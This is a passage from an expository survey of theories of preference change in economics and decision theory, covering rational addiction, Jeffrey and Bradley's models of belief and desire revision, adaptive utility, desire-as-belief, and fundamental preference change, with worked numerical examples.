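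The theory also explains why clothes have fashions and car pistons do not, because fashion requires goods that other people can see and that wear out fairly soon. Fickle tastes alone give no reason to expect this difference. But Stigler and Becker add that a new style must be a novelty that others will come to approve, and they do not explain why people approve of some novelties and not others. Their theory may therefore still depend partly on changes in taste among the people whose approval the buyer wants.

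### Addicts who look ahead

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the account of heroin into a general theory of addiction. Their addict is rational in that she has stable preferences and follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. At each moment her utility is *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), where *c* is her consumption of the addictive good, *y* is her consumption of everything else, and *S* is a stock built up by her past consumption of *c*. The stock grows as she consumes and fades at a constant rate *δ*, so its rate of change is *c* − *δS*. She maximises her total lifetime utility, discounting later utility at a constant rate *σ*.

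With a harmful good, a larger stock lowers her utility and perhaps her earnings. The full price of a cigarette is therefore what the shop charges plus the value of the later harm, and a rational smoker takes both into account. But a larger stock also makes the next cigarette more valuable to her. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. In the version of the model that they solve, this happens when

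(*σ* + 2*δ*) × *a* > *b*.

Here *a* measures how much the stock adds to the value of consuming another unit, and *b* measures how fast the harm from additional stock increases. The left side is greater for people who discount the future heavily, so they are more prone to addiction.

If this effect is strong enough, small differences in the stock have large consequences. Suppose a person's stock fades by 20 per cent a year, and her best plan is to consume 0.3*S* − 1. With a stock of 10 she consumes 2, which exactly replaces what fades, so the stock stays at 10. With a stock of 11 she consumes 2.3 and loses 2.2, so the stock grows and she consumes more each year. With a stock of 9 she consumes 1.7 and loses 1.8, so the stock shrinks and she gradually gives up. Becker and Murphy call the stock of 10 an unstable steady state. They use the idea to explain why few people consistently smoke a little,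 and how a temporary event can have permanent effects. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of combat in Vietnam may build up enough stock to stay addicted at home, though he would have given up the drug if he had never gone.

Quitting abruptly also fits the model. When present and future consumption are linked strongly enough, an addict whose consumption is below a certain threshold does best to stop at once. She accepts a great deal of pain now for a larger gain later, so her choice not to cut down gradually need not be a sign of weak will. Becker and Murphy compare addicts who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. On their account, both have yet to find a way of doing it whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

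Some critics of the earlier paper complained that it implied addicts are happy. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because a death or a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. They also deny that their theory is a change-of-taste theory in different words. In some rival accounts, an addictive and a non-addictive personality fight for control, and the non-addictive one joins Alcoholics Anonymous to restrain the other, whereas in Becker and Murphy's theory the addict carries out one plan throughout.

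The theory that tastes are stable is open to counterexamples. A smoker who pays for a clinic to make quitting less painful fits it well. Dietrich and List's drinker, who stays out of the bar as a precaution, fits it less well if he would also want a friend to stop him inside, because that would mean his ranking had reversed.

### Whether hidden capital explains more than changing tastes

Stigler and Becker complained that appeals to changing tastes were "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures", but Jacobs's complaint about unobservable factors applies to their own consumption capital. Stigler and Becker answered that economists can estimate the elasticity of demand for a commodity from the effects of changes in the prices of the goods and time that go into it. If people's use of something grows with exposure, elastic demand suggests a beneficial addiction and inelastic demand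 a harmful one. The classification then does not depend only on the behaviour it was meant to explain.

The answer is good but limited, and the theory needed further additions. In Becker and Murphy's original equation, everyone who has never smoked has a stock of zero, so the equation does not explain why some teenagers are more drawn to smoking than others. Becker and Murphy found this "unattractive" and added a term that allows events in a person's life to raise the stock directly. A single stock also could not produce alternating binges and diets, so they used two, weight and "eating capital". We can at least measure weight. We can also measure many of the events, such as divorce and unemployment, and check whether people drink more after them. But an economist who thinks that divorce changes people's tastes would also expect people to drink more after a divorce.

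The two papers also show that stable tastes imply little without added assumptions. Stigler and Becker expected taxes to have only a small effect on how much addicts use a harmful drug. Becker and Murphy concluded that a permanent price rise may have a modest effect at first, but that in the long run demand tends to respond more for addictive goods than for others. They cite estimates that a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes eventually reduces smoking by about 6 per cent. The predictions may not contradict each other, since the first is about existing addicts and the second also covers people who never start. Still, the difference comes from the papers' assumptions about demand and capital, since tastes are equally stable in both.

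Impatience is a further difficulty for this view. Stigler and Becker wrote that a consistent application of stable preferences leaves no room for discounting the future, and that they knew of no important behaviour that discounting helped to explain. Eleven years later, discounting was one of Becker and Murphy's main explanations of why some people become addicted and others do not. Becker and Murphy point out that an old person may act impatiently only because she has few years left, but that cannot explain a difference between two healthy people of 25. If one of them simply cares less about the future, a defender of the theory can still say that each person's tastes are stable over time, but no longer that everyone's tastes are the same.

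Becker and Murphy's best reply is a prediction that economists have tested statistically. If smokers look ahead, they should smoke less now when they learn that cigarettes will be more expensive next year. Myopic smokers would not react until the price rose. This test can distinguish foresight from myopia, but it can't show that tastes are stable, because a foresighted person's tastes might still change. Someone who expects smoking now to strengthen her taste for cigarettes next year also has a reason to cut down when she hears that they will be more expensive.

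A deeper disagreement concerns how much of a person's past any such model can hold. *De gustibus est disputandum* (Emmett, 2006) replies to Stigler and Becker as Frank Knight, a Chicago economist who died before their paper appeared, might have done, and supports the reply with passages from his work. Knight agreed that a science needs a subject matter that will "stay put", but he thought that how a person responds to something depends largely on his history, which by adulthood has made him too individual to classify. Becker and Murphy also make people's responses depend on their history, but they reduce that history to one or two numbers. In their model, two drinkers with the same stock, tastes and circumstances should behave alike, however each built up that stock, which Knight would not have expected. Knight also wanted to reverse the maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. He held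 that only value judgements can be discussed, and that when people seem to disagree about a fact, they are really disagreeing about how to evaluate the evidence.

### Drugs, growing up and the brain

Heroin acts on the brain as well as making euphoria more expensive. If preferences are mental states realised by brain processes, a drug that alters those processes could alter preferences without working through prices or skill. Growing up could do the same. A child who finds romance boring becomes a teenager preoccupied with it, and it is hard to believe that greater efficiency at producing romance fully explains the change. It would be surprising if no such process changed a person's fundamental preferences.

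Becker and Murphy can answer part of this objection. They describe their stock as covering the physical and mental effects of past consumption, so they already allow that heroin changes the user's mind. They claim only that she ranks whole courses of consumption and stock the same way before and after. In Broome's terms, they treat the stock as an object of preference rather than a cause. On their account, a person who has never used heroin evaluates life as an addict with the same function that she will use if she becomes one. This may be true of someone who dreads addiction and hates it when it comes, but it is not true of someone who would now be horrified to become a contented addict and who, once she is one, sees nothing wrong with it.

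The teenager's case is harder to fit into the theory, because his interest in romance did not grow out of earlier consumption. The theory would have to treat puberty as one more event that changes his stock. An economist who uses utility only to summarise choices may not mind this, but then can't claim to have found something in the teenager that stayed the same.

### Skill and taste

The case for stable tastes depends most on distinguishing skill at enjoying music from a taste for it. The Mises Daily article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* points out that, in ordinary speech, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would say her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker can accept this usage and still say that her preferences among commodities are the same.

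Both descriptions fit the listener in the table. Her appreciation is her skill multiplied by her hours of listening, *t*. Substituting this into 4√*M* + *Z* gives a utility of 4√*t* + *Z* when she is a novice and about 5.7√*t* + *Z* when she is experienced. An economist who defines utility over hours of music will say that her taste for music has grown, while one who defines it over appreciation will say that her skill has grown. Both will predict that she listens for 4 hours at first and 8 hours later. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls Becker's theory a rearrangement of conventional consumer theory, since one can derive the conventional theory from it, as Becker admitted.

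To say more than this, we need a measure of the listener's skill that doesn't depend on how much she enjoys the music. We could test whether she can follow a fugue or hear a change of key. But a retired critic may pass every test and still be bored by music. She listens less than she used to, though she is as skilled as ever. Stigler and Becker could say that she now produces less appreciation with the same skill. In that case "appreciation" means enjoyment, and the capital she has lost is her capacity to enjoy music, which is what most people mean by a taste for it.

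The two descriptions differ about whether she should want to acquire the skill. In Stigler and Becker's model, 14 and 18 are values of the same function, so the novice has a reason to take lessons if they are cheap enough. If her tastes will change instead, we cannot infer from the higher number that she would now welcome the change, just as we could not with Yaari's whisky drinker. People take courses in music appreciation because they expect to enjoy music more afterwards, and Stigler and Becker's model describes them well.

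Stigler and Becker's account does not describe Ruth if, at 20, she disapproves of her later love of quiet. Suppose a few summers in a village would make her very good at enjoying country life. On their account, this skill is valuable capital that takes only a few summers to acquire, and she should acquire it if it would not make her worse at enjoying the city. She refuses because she does not want to become a person who would be content in the country. If she acquires the skill anyway and is glad of it at 40, no single utility function can represent her rankings at both ages.

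## The view that only beliefs change

Stigler and Becker kept tastes fixed by letting prices and skills vary. A person's fundamental desires could also stay fixed if every change in her preferences came from learning something. This version is easier to refute than the ones that can fit any behaviour, because decision theory has strict rules for revising beliefs, and those rules limit how her preferences can change.

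### How learning reverses a preference

Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, describe a diner who wants to eat the sushi on his plate until he learns that the fish is old. Both before and after he learns this, he ranks eating fresh sushi first, eating nothing second and eating old sushi last. He wanted to eat because he assumed the fish was fresh, and now that he knows it is old, he would rather eat nothing.

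If we had no words for the state of the fish, we could only compare "he eats" with "he does not eat", and we would have to say that his ranking of possibilities had reversed. Lang and van der Torre also mention a person who tires of her favourite mustard and starts to prefer another brand, though she need not have learned anything about either. Someone who thinks only beliefs change has to treat her boredom as a fact about the world that she has discovered.

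The view appeals partly because it explains when a change of preference is rational. According to Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, expected utility is the standard model of extrinsic desires. If the diner was right to change his mind about the fish, he was also right to stop wanting it. Most writers think we cannot judge a change of intrinsic desire rational or irrational in this way, though Spohn thinks we can. The view that only beliefs change avoids this question because it holds that intrinsic desires stay the same.

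### Jeffrey's desirabilities

Savage assigned utilities to outcomes, probabilities to states and expected utilities to acts, so it is easy to say which part learning affects. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped these divisions in his book *The Logic of Decision*. In his theory, people have beliefs and desires about propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will be invited to lunch". The desirability of a proposition, written *v*, measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. If *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, then

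*v*(*X* or *Y*) = [*v*(*X*)*p*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*)*p*(*Y*)] / [*p*(*X*) + *p*(*Y*)].

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. A tautology, such as "either it will rain or it won't", is no news, so its desirability is usually set at 0.

The philosopher Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, illustrates the theory with a lunch invitation. His friend always serves either takeaway pizza, which he likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely eat. He expects lasagne, so he is not keen to go. Then his wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, which makes him certain that it will be pizza. With invented numbers, his attitudes might be as follows:

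| Proposition | Probability before | Desirability before | Probability after | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited, pizza | 0.1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Invited, lasagne | 0.4 | −3.5 | 0 | none |
| Not invited | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Invited | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Before the reminder, an invitation has a desirability of (6.5 × 0.1 − 3.5 × 0.4) / 0.5 = −1.5, lower than the 1.5 for no invitation. After the reminder, an invitation is more desirable than no invitation.

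The desirability of a pizza lunch has also fallen, from 6.5 to 2.5, although he likes pizza as much as ever. Desirability measures how much better or worse a piece of news is than what he expects on average. The reminder raised that average by 4, so the desirabilities of a pizza lunch and of a day without an invitation both fell by 4. The gap between them is still 5, so for these two only the zero point has changed.

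So in Jeffrey's theory the desirabilities themselves move whenever someone learns something, and we need another way to say what stays fixed. Bradley uses conditional desirability, which is how much a person wants one thing on the supposition that another is true. With the tautology at 0, the desirability of *X* given *A* is

*v*(*X* | *A*) = *v*(*X* and *A*) − *v*(*A*).

Suppose a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if his hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. When he phones and learns that they are serving fish, he should prefer white, as he already did on that supposition. Bradley calls a person's attitudes given *A* rigid if learning *A* leaves them all unchanged. A person can become certain of *A* and still violate this condition. Someone who learns about the effects of alcohol by drinking a lot of it, or about a snake in the house by stepping on it, may end up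 with attitudes that do not follow from the information.

*Conditional desirability* explains that a conditional attitude is one of a person's present attitudes, not a forecast of the attitude she would acquire on learning that the condition holds. At 20, Ruth thinks that loving quiet would be a kind of giving up. On the supposition that she will have country tastes at 40, she wants her later self to live in the city. If she later discovers that she has those tastes and updates rigidly, she should still want to live in the city. If she prefers the country instead, learning about her tastes cannot fully explain the change.

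### Three models of preference change

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Bradley examines how far fixed tastes can explain behaviour and compares three ways of revising preferences. In the classical conditioning model, a person's fundamental desires and her fundamental beliefs both stay fixed, and only her information changes. When she becomes certain of *A*, her new probability for any proposition *X* is her old probability for *X* given *A*, written *p*(*X* | *A*).

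The Jeffrey conditioning model keeps her fundamental desires fixed but lets her prior beliefs change too. She may hear something on a bad telephone line, or half remember it, and become more confident without becoming certain. Let *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on be possibilities of which exactly one is true, and let *q* be her new probabilities. Then

*q*(*X*) = Σ *p*(*X* | *A*ᵢ) *q*(*A*ᵢ).

She keeps her views about what would follow from each possibility and changes only how likely she thinks each one is. One of Dietrich and List's objections is that conditioning can never bring back a possibility the person has ruled out. This model also avoids that objection, because a later shift can reverse an earlier one as long as every *A*ᵢ keeps some probability.

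In the third model, generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can change as well. Writing *w* for her new desirabilities, Bradley gives the rule

*w*(*X*) = Σ [*v*(*X* and *A*ᵢ) + *w*(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] *q*(*A*ᵢ | *X*).

The term *w*(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ) is the change in the desirability of *A*ᵢ. Everything that involves *A*ᵢ shifts by the same amount, and the result is averaged using the new probabilities.

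Each model can move Ruth to the country, starting from her utilities and probabilities in story (a). (The table leaves out the constant that would keep a tautology at 0.)

| | Probability of good work | Country with work | Country without work | Country overall | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at first | 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Classical: she learns that the work exists | 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
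| Jeffrey: she hears an unconfirmed report | 0.6 | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Generalised: she comes to care less about work | 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 |

Only the first two changes fit the view that beliefs alone change. In the last row, Ruth has the same beliefs as before and minds unemployment less. The rule specifies how her other preferences should change. If a cottage near the station used to add half a unit to country life without work, it still does, so the value of that life with the cottage rises from 2.5 to 6.5. But the rule does not explain where her new attitude to work came from.

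Bradley says that preferences change because of both beliefs and tastes, but he sets tastes aside in his 2007 paper. He also doubts that conditioning is right in every case. Someone who learns that a colleague is going to take the bus may infer that he knows the bus to be reliable, and so revise her estimate of how likely he is to be late if he takes it. This revision violates rigidity but is not irrational. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and neglects an important way in which preferences change, and compares it with a model of preference revision by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

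### Why learning cannot produce a reversal foreseen with certainty

The walker with the umbrella is about to hear the forecast. She thinks it has a 0.4 chance of being bad and a 0.6 chance of being good. She will give rain a probability of 0.6 after a bad forecast and 0.1 after a good one. Her present probability of rain is the weighted average of these, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. Going out without an umbrella will have an expected utility of 4 after a bad forecast and 9 after a good one. Its expected utility now is the weighted average, 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.

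This always happens if utility is fixed and the person revises her beliefs by conditioning. Let *E*₁ to *E*ₙ be the things she might learn, exactly one of which she will learn. After learning *E*ᵢ, she will give act *f* the expected utility

*U*ᵢ(*f*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *E*ᵢ) *u*(*f*(*s*)).

To find the average of these later values, we multiply each by the probability of *E*ᵢ and add them up:

Σᵢ *P*(*E*ᵢ) *U*ᵢ(*f*) = Σₛ [Σᵢ *P*(*E*ᵢ) *P*(*s* | *E*ᵢ)] *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) = *U*(*f*).

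The sum in square brackets is the probability of state *s*, added up over all the ways *s* could be true. We can rearrange the terms this way only because *u* is the same function whatever she learns.

If an agent is certain that she will prefer act *B* to act *A* whatever she learns, then every later value of *B* is higher than the corresponding value of *A*, so *B* has the higher average. These averages are the acts' expected utilities today, so she must already prefer *B*.

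Suppose that Ruth, at 20, can sign a binding agreement about where she will live from 40 on. She would choose the city, yet she is certain that at 40 she will wish she had chosen the country, whatever she learns in between. These attitudes are inconsistent if her utility function is fixed and she updates her beliefs by conditioning, because learning alone cannot lead her to a preference that she is certain she will have but does not have now. This problem does not arise in story (a), because there she could not foresee that her preference would change. At 20 she thought it three times as likely that she would find no good work in the country as that she would find some, and if she had found none, she would have gone on preferring the city.

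The argument does allow for very probable reversals. Suppose Ruth assigns the city a utility of 5 and thinks that the country has a 0.9 chance of suiting her moderately well, with a utility of 6, and a 0.1 chance of making her ill, with a utility of −14. The country's expected utility is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−14) = 4, so she prefers the city, although she is 90 per cent sure that she will come to prefer the country. The small chance of very bad news outweighs the large chance of mildly good news. Anyone who explains a likely reversal by learning should therefore be able to say what unlikely news would be bad enough to outweigh the likely good news. If Ruth can think of nothing that would make country life much worse than she expects, and still prefers the city while thinking that she will probably change her mind, the explanation is doubtful.

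The derivation needs several assumptions besides fixed utility:

- The acts and their outcomes have to be the same at both times. If Ruth values making the decision at 40, then signing an agreement at 20 and moving freely at 40 lead to different outcomes.
- She has to expect to revise her beliefs by conditioning. More generally, her present probabilities have to be the average of the ones she expects to have later. Someone who expects to forget things, or to fall for a persuasive estate agent, does not satisfy this. Jeffrey's formula does not guarantee it either, since it does not restrict where the new probabilities come from.
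- She must have thought of everything she might learn and given each possibility a probability.
- The probabilities of what she might learn must not depend on which act she considers.

Defenders of conditioning usually support the second assumption with a betting argument. If someone commits to any other policy for revising her beliefs, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that each look fair to her when she accepts them but together guarantee her a loss. Bradley notes that people disagree about how much this proves. Even if the argument works, it shows only how Ruth ought to revise her beliefs, and a real person who foresees a reversal may just be reasoning badly.

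The fourth assumption is built into Savage's theory but not into Jeffrey's. Suppose Ruth would be slightly happier in the country whether or not her career fails. If it succeeds, her utility is 9 in the country and 8 if she stays where she is. If it fails, the figures are 3 and 2. But she thinks that people who move to the country have usually failed. If she gives failure a probability of 0.9 if she moves and 0.1 if she stays, moving has a desirability of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6 and staying has 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. The news that she will stay is therefore much better than the news that she will move, though she would prefer the country whatever she learned about her career.

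Bradley derives the averaging result for Jeffrey's theory in cases without this complication. In his example, he suffers from hay fever and would like to eat lunch outside only if there is little pollen in the air. The pollen count has no bearing on whether his friend sets the table outside. The desirability of eating outside is then the average of its desirability given low pollen and its desirability given high pollen, weighted by the probability of each pollen level. When the count turns out to be low, he wants to eat outside after all. He could have hoped for this change of mind beforehand, but he could not have been sure of it.

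### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

People often don't know what they like. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, points out that standard Bayesian theory allows for uncertainty about the state of the world but not about how valuable the consequences are. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot had proposed a way to include uncertainty about value, called adaptive utility. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops their theory for people who start out unsure of their preferences and learn about them by trial.

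Suppose a visitor to Japan has never eaten natto, a dish of fermented soya beans that some people love and others hate. She thinks there is an even chance that she is a natto lover. Natto for breakfast has a utility of 10 for her if she is and 0 if she isn't. Toast has a utility of 6 either way. If she is staying for one morning, she should have toast, because natto has an expected utility of only 5.

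If she is staying for two mornings and the utilities of her breakfasts add up, she should try the natto. Half the time she will love it and have it again, for a total of 20. The other half she will hate it and have toast the next day, for a total of 6. The average is 13, while two mornings of toast give her 12. After the first mouthful, her expected utility for the next day's natto rises from 5 to 10 or drops to 0. These average to 5, as the derivation requires. Only her probability of being a natto lover has changed, though her preference for toast or natto on the second morning is likely to look like a new taste.

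The calculation requires the utilities for both tastes to be on one scale, as in the table of Ruth's city and country tastes. Houlding addresses how to construct utilities that are comparable in this way, or "commensurable".

Adaptive utility fits the visitor if she always had a taste for natto and her first mouthful revealed it. It does not fit someone who dislikes natto for weeks and grows to love it because she keeps eating it. Her early verdicts were correct, and knowing more about her palate on the first day would not have changed them. If she foresaw that she would acquire the taste and was glad of it, a fixed ranking of whole histories can still describe her. Some experiences, which philosophers call transformative, may both teach people what something is like and change what they care about.

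### Desires as beliefs about what is good

Ruth and her later self disagree about what makes a life good, not about what she enjoys. Perhaps this change of mind is also a change of belief.

The philosopher David Lewis formulated the idea as the desire-as-belief thesis. As Bradley and Stefansson state it, a rational person desires a proposition *A* exactly as much as she believes *G*, the proposition that *A* is good, so *v*(*A*) = *p*(*G*), where *v* measures desire and *p* measures belief. Lewis saw the thesis as a way to deny Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. If the thesis is true, a person who becomes convinced that something is good will want it without needing a separate desire.

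Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with decision theory. The simplest form of his argument assumes that learning that *A* is true does not change how desirable *A* is, an assumption now known as Invariance. According to the thesis, the desirability of *A* is *p*(*G*) before the agent learns this and *p*(*G* | *A*) afterwards. By Invariance, these are equal, so *A* and *G* are probabilistically independent. Since the thesis applies to every rational state of belief, they must remain independent whatever else the agent learns.

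Learning something new can make *p*(*G*) and *p*(*G* | *A*) unequal, although the thesis requires them to be equal. Suppose an agent treats *A* and *G* as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2, so the four combinations of truth and falsity each have a probability of 1/4. She then learns that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves three, each with a probability of 1/3. *G* is true in two of the three, so *p*(*G*) is now 2/3. *A* is also true in two, but *G* is true in only one of those, so *p*(*G* | *A*) is still 1/2.

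Stefánsson (2014) replies in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Invariance is false and even inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory, on which Lewis relied. If desirability measures how welcome a piece of news is, it should change when the news becomes old. Once the lunch guest is certain that he is having pizza, hearing it again is worth nothing to him. Bradley's formula gives the same result, since *v*(*A* | *A*) = *v*(*A*) − *v*(*A*) = 0.

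Jeffrey and others define the conditional desirability of *X* given *A* as *v*(*X* and *A*). On that definition *v*(*A* | *A*) = *v*(*A*), as Lewis needs. The two definitions differ by a constant, so they rank everything the same way, and Bradley accepts that we cannot choose between them on grounds of rational preference. The choice still matters here because the thesis equates desirability with a probability, and we can't add an arbitrary constant to a probability.

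Giving up Invariance also creates a problem for the thesis. If the desirability of the pizza lunch drops to 0 when the guest becomes certain of it, his probability that the lunch is good should drop to 0 too. Yet he has no reason to think it has stopped being good. Bradley and Stefansson avoid this by denying that propositions about value have fixed contents. For example, "the lunch is good" might mean that it is better than what the guest currently expects, and what he expects changes as he learns. They also allow more than two levels of goodness, so that how much a person desires something depends on how good she expects it to be. They show that this version of the thesis is consistent with Bayesian decision theory.

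Even if some version of the thesis is true, not all of Ruth's changes are learning. The averaging argument applies to beliefs about goodness as it does to other beliefs, so if Ruth at 20 were certain that the evidence would convince her that a quiet life is better, she should already believe it. But she expects to believe this later and thinks she will be wrong. She regards the future change as a loss of judgement, whatever she will call it at 40. And if "a quiet life is good" expresses different propositions at 20 and at 40, she can accept the sentence at 40 without having changed her mind about what she rejected at 20.

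### Outcomes that nobody had thought of

Conditioning moves probability among possibilities that a person already has in mind, but sometimes she thinks of a new one. Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, distinguishes revising attitudes from extending them to a larger domain, as people do when they become aware of new prospects. A utility function defined on the old outcomes assigns no utility to a new one, and the new outcome's utility can't be calculated from the old utilities.

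Suppose Ruth at 20 thinks that if she lived in the country, she would find either good work nearby, with a probability of 0.25, or no good work, with a probability of 0.75. She has never imagined living in a village and doing a city job by computer. When this occurs to her, she has to decide how likely it is and how much she would like it. Say she gives it a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 9.

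The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule on which Ruth should keep the ratios between her other probabilities. The old possibilities were in the ratio of 1 to 3, so she divides the remaining 0.6 between them as 0.15 and 0.45. The rule is called "reverse Bayesianism" because conditioning would undo it. If Ruth learned that computer work was impossible after all, she would return to 0.25 and 0.75. In Karni and Vierø's theory, her preferences among gambles on the old outcomes also stay the same, so those outcomes keep their utilities of 8 and 2. The expected utility of the country is now 0.4 × 9 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.45 × 2 = 5.7, and she prefers it to the city. Bradley endorses a more general version of the rule, on which her new attitudes, conditional on the old possibilities, should match her old attitudes.

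The rule's result depends on how she described the old possibilities. If she had called the second one "no good work nearby", computer work would be one way for it to be true. Its probability would then have risen from 0.75 to 0.85, and the ratio to good work nearby would no longer be 3 to 1. Its desirability would have risen from 2 to (0.4 × 9 + 0.45 × 2) / 0.85, or about 5.3. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* raises a problem for Bradley's general version and argues that no plausible restriction on the rule would solve it. It proposes considering the dispositional attitudes people have towards propositions they are unaware of. Ruth at 20 may be disposed to welcome computer work as soon as anyone mentions it, even though she has never thought about it.

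Whether her utility has changed depends on what we compare. Mathematically, a function with a larger domain is a different function. But the test for a change of utility compares how she evaluates the same fully described outcome at two times. If the old outcomes were fully described and keep their values up to a change of scale, she has not changed her mind about any of them, and she has no earlier value for the new outcome to compare with the present one. When she finds that "no good work nearby" covered two very different lives, it turns out that she had given the old value of 2 to only one of them, and that life still has a utility of 2.

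So an extension need not be a change of values, but it is more than a change of belief. Ruth had to form a new preference that her beliefs and old utilities did not determine. If she was already disposed to like computer work, we could say that the extension brought out that disposition. If she wasn't, she made up her mind for the first time.

Growing awareness also limits the averaging argument, which assumed that Ruth had thought of everything she might learn. She might expect something she hasn't thought of to make the country attractive to her, yet be unable to assign it a probability or utility. But growing awareness cannot explain why she ranks *h* and *k* in opposite ways at 20 and at 40. At 20 she has both complete histories in mind, including her love of quiet, and nothing new about either occurs to her later.

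## The view that utility itself changes

At 20, Ruth prefers *h*, the history with city life, to *k*, the one with country life, but at 40 she prefers *k*. Some philosophers think that she now wants something different. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) defend this view in their short book *Preference Change*. They argue that some preferences are not based on other preferences, and that events can change these preferences without giving the person a reason to change them.

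### Preferences that rest on no others

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if the person does not have it because of another preference and a belief. "Because" could refer either to what makes it true that she has the preference or to what justifies it. They assume that the two go together in a well-functioning mind, though one can occur without the other. Someone's preference for studying mathematics over sociology might somehow depend on her preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees, even though she has no belief connecting them. Her preference for Bowie would then underlie her preference for mathematics without justifying it.

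The same preference can be fundamental for one person and derived for another. One believer wants to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it. Another wants to do good because she wants to obey God. If both stopped believing that God commands the good, the first would lose her reason to obey and the second her reason to do good. A preference can also be both fundamental and derived. A citizen may prefer democracy to dictatorship for its own sake and also because she thinks it reduces corruption. She would then still prefer democracy even if she turned out to be wrong about corruption.

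Information can cause a fundamental change in what someone wants, as when she hears of a death and loses her taste for parties. In Strohmaier and Messerli's version, she learns of the death from a letter, which also changes what she wants.

A defender of fixed utility could say that the mourner stays at home because she expects to cry in public, and that she would still enjoy a party if she could get through it. Strohmaier and Messerli exclude this by stipulation, so the letter illustrates what a fundamental change would be but does not show that mourners often undergo one. Their case that such changes happen rests mainly on how drugs and growing up affect the brain, though they also cite pregnancy, sleep deprivation and brain damage. These effects make it likely that fundamental preferences sometimes change, but they do not show which changes in preference are fundamental.

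### Whether any preference is independent of belief

Bradley doubts that people have preferences that are independent of their beliefs. He was responding to the economist Ken Binmore, who called a preference intrinsic if nothing the person could learn would change it. Bradley points out that people usually want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if others would envy them enough to kill them. He thinks even a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry depends on beliefs.

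Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a fundamental preference need not be immune to information. The mourner's liking for company was fundamental, yet the information in a letter ended it. Bradley's remarks threaten their view only if he means that every preference rests on further preferences and beliefs. In that case, they argue, the chain of supporting preferences would have to be infinite or circular. An infinite chain is impossible because a finite mind cannot store infinitely many preferences. A circular one would be odd, because someone might then prefer philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, and prefer thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance.

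They also point out that people often can't justify their tastes. Someone may prefer the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5 because she spent happy hours as a child with a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking*. Those hours caused her preference but don't justify it.

The argument about chains assumes that justification runs in one direction. Someone who thinks a person's attitudes justify one another as a group would not accept it. But even in such a group, a change may start with a desire and spread to other attitudes. Bradley allows for this, and Strohmaier and Messerli say much of their account could be restated in these terms.

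Bradley's examples also concern outcomes that are not fully described. "Being rich" does not specify whether anyone wants to kill you for it. Once the description includes this, and that the chocolate ice cream is safe to eat, the person's preference between the outcomes no longer depends on their beliefs about those things.

### How the rest of a ranking adjusts

Strohmaier and Messerli think a theory of changing preferences needs a precise model of how they change. Bradley's generalised conditioning provides one for desirabilities. Hansson provides a similar model for rankings, without using probabilities or utilities. His model starts from the assumption that one preference has changed and determines what else has to change with it.

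Hansson represents a person's state of mind by a set of rankings. The person has a preference only if every ranking in the set agrees on it. This allows for people who haven't made up their minds. A reader may know that she prefers one of two books, *The Dispossessed* or *The Lord of the Rings*, to *Death on the Nile* but forget which one. Some rankings in her set put the first book above *Death on the Nile* and the others put the second above it, so neither preference is settled. Hansson distinguishes four kinds of change. In a revision, the person acquires a preference, and in a contraction, the person gives one up. The other two add an alternative to those being compared or remove one.

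Grüne, in *Rational Causes*, his doctoral thesis, gives an example with three restaurants. Hubert prefers Thai food to Italian and Italian to Chinese, and therefore Thai to Chinese. Some time later he finds that he now prefers Chinese to Thai. If he changed only this preference, he would prefer Thai to Italian, Italian to Chinese and Chinese to Thai, which is a circle. If we leave out ties, three rankings put Chinese above Thai:

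| New ranking | Thai over Italian | Italian over Chinese | Thai over Chinese | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Thai, Italian | Kept | Reversed | Reversed | 2 |
| Italian, Chinese, Thai | Reversed | Kept | Reversed | 2 |
| Chinese, Italian, Thai | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | 3 |

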